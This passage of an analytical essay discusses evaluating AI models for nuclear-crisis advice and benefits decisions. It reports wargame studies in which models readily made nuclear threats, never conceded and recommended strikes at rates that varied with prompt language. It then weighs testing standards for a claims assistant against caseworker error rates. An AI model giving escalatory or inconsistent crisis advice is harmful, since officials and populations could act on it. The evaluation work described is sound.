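Small changes to a simulation can alter the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives models nine rounds of fixed history between two invented countries and asks for the tenth move, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. That counts against relying on those models for such advice, whichever answer is right, because the recommendation shouldn't depend on the language of the question.

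A wargame's rules can affect the outcome as much as the model does. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, models readily made nuclear threats and never offered even symbolic concessions when they were losing. But in two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and the game's random escalation turned it into all-out nuclear war. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's simulations. In their own game, the models found peaceful solutions until one side was explicitly ordered to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games, and they both changed the goals and let players write their own moves, so they can't say which change mattered.

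Simulations can disprove that a model gives consistent advice and reveal what makes its advice change, but they can't show how often it would give dangerous advice in a real crisis or what officials would do with that advice. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* therefore recommends using open-ended wargames to stress-test models that might influence decisions, but not to prove that they are safe.

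### The objection that the standards are too high

These tests take time, and the present system harms people in the meantime. Magesh and colleagues cite evidence that 44% of refusals of US food assistance are incorrect, and that the share of unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. Agencies also don't require new caseworkers to decide 30,000 claims without a serious mistake.

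The objection is partly right. Suppose caseworkers make the serious mistake once in 200 applications and the assistant makes it once in 1,000. If the office waited a year for proof that the assistant's rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000, its caseworkers would make about 520 of these mistakes, while the assistant would have made 104. The office should judge the assistant against its caseworkers, as OMB already requires. This comparison also needs fewer test cases, because about 600 without the mistake are enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 200.

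It is still reasonable to ask for more evidence about software than about one person, because an assistant that misapplies a rule can affect every similar claim until someone notices, while a caseworker's mistake affects only that caseworker's claims. Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud using a detection system it introduced in 2013, and some of them faced fines of up to $100,000. Caseworkers are inconsistent too, but their errors are less likely to all be in the same direction.

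Delay is also less of a problem if the office introduces the assistant in stages. It could let the assistant speed up clear approvals in the first month, while caseworkers decide every refusal and the office gathers more evidence. Too little testing may be a more common problem than delay. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that US states are increasingly using AI in benefits programmes, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

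The comparison with people is harder to make for crisis advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so nobody can say whether agreement on 43% of prompts is worse than a group of officials would reach. Because a nuclear strike can't be undone, while the office can later pay someone it wrongly refused, governments can reasonably keep language models out of decisions about nuclear strikes until someone has made the comparison.
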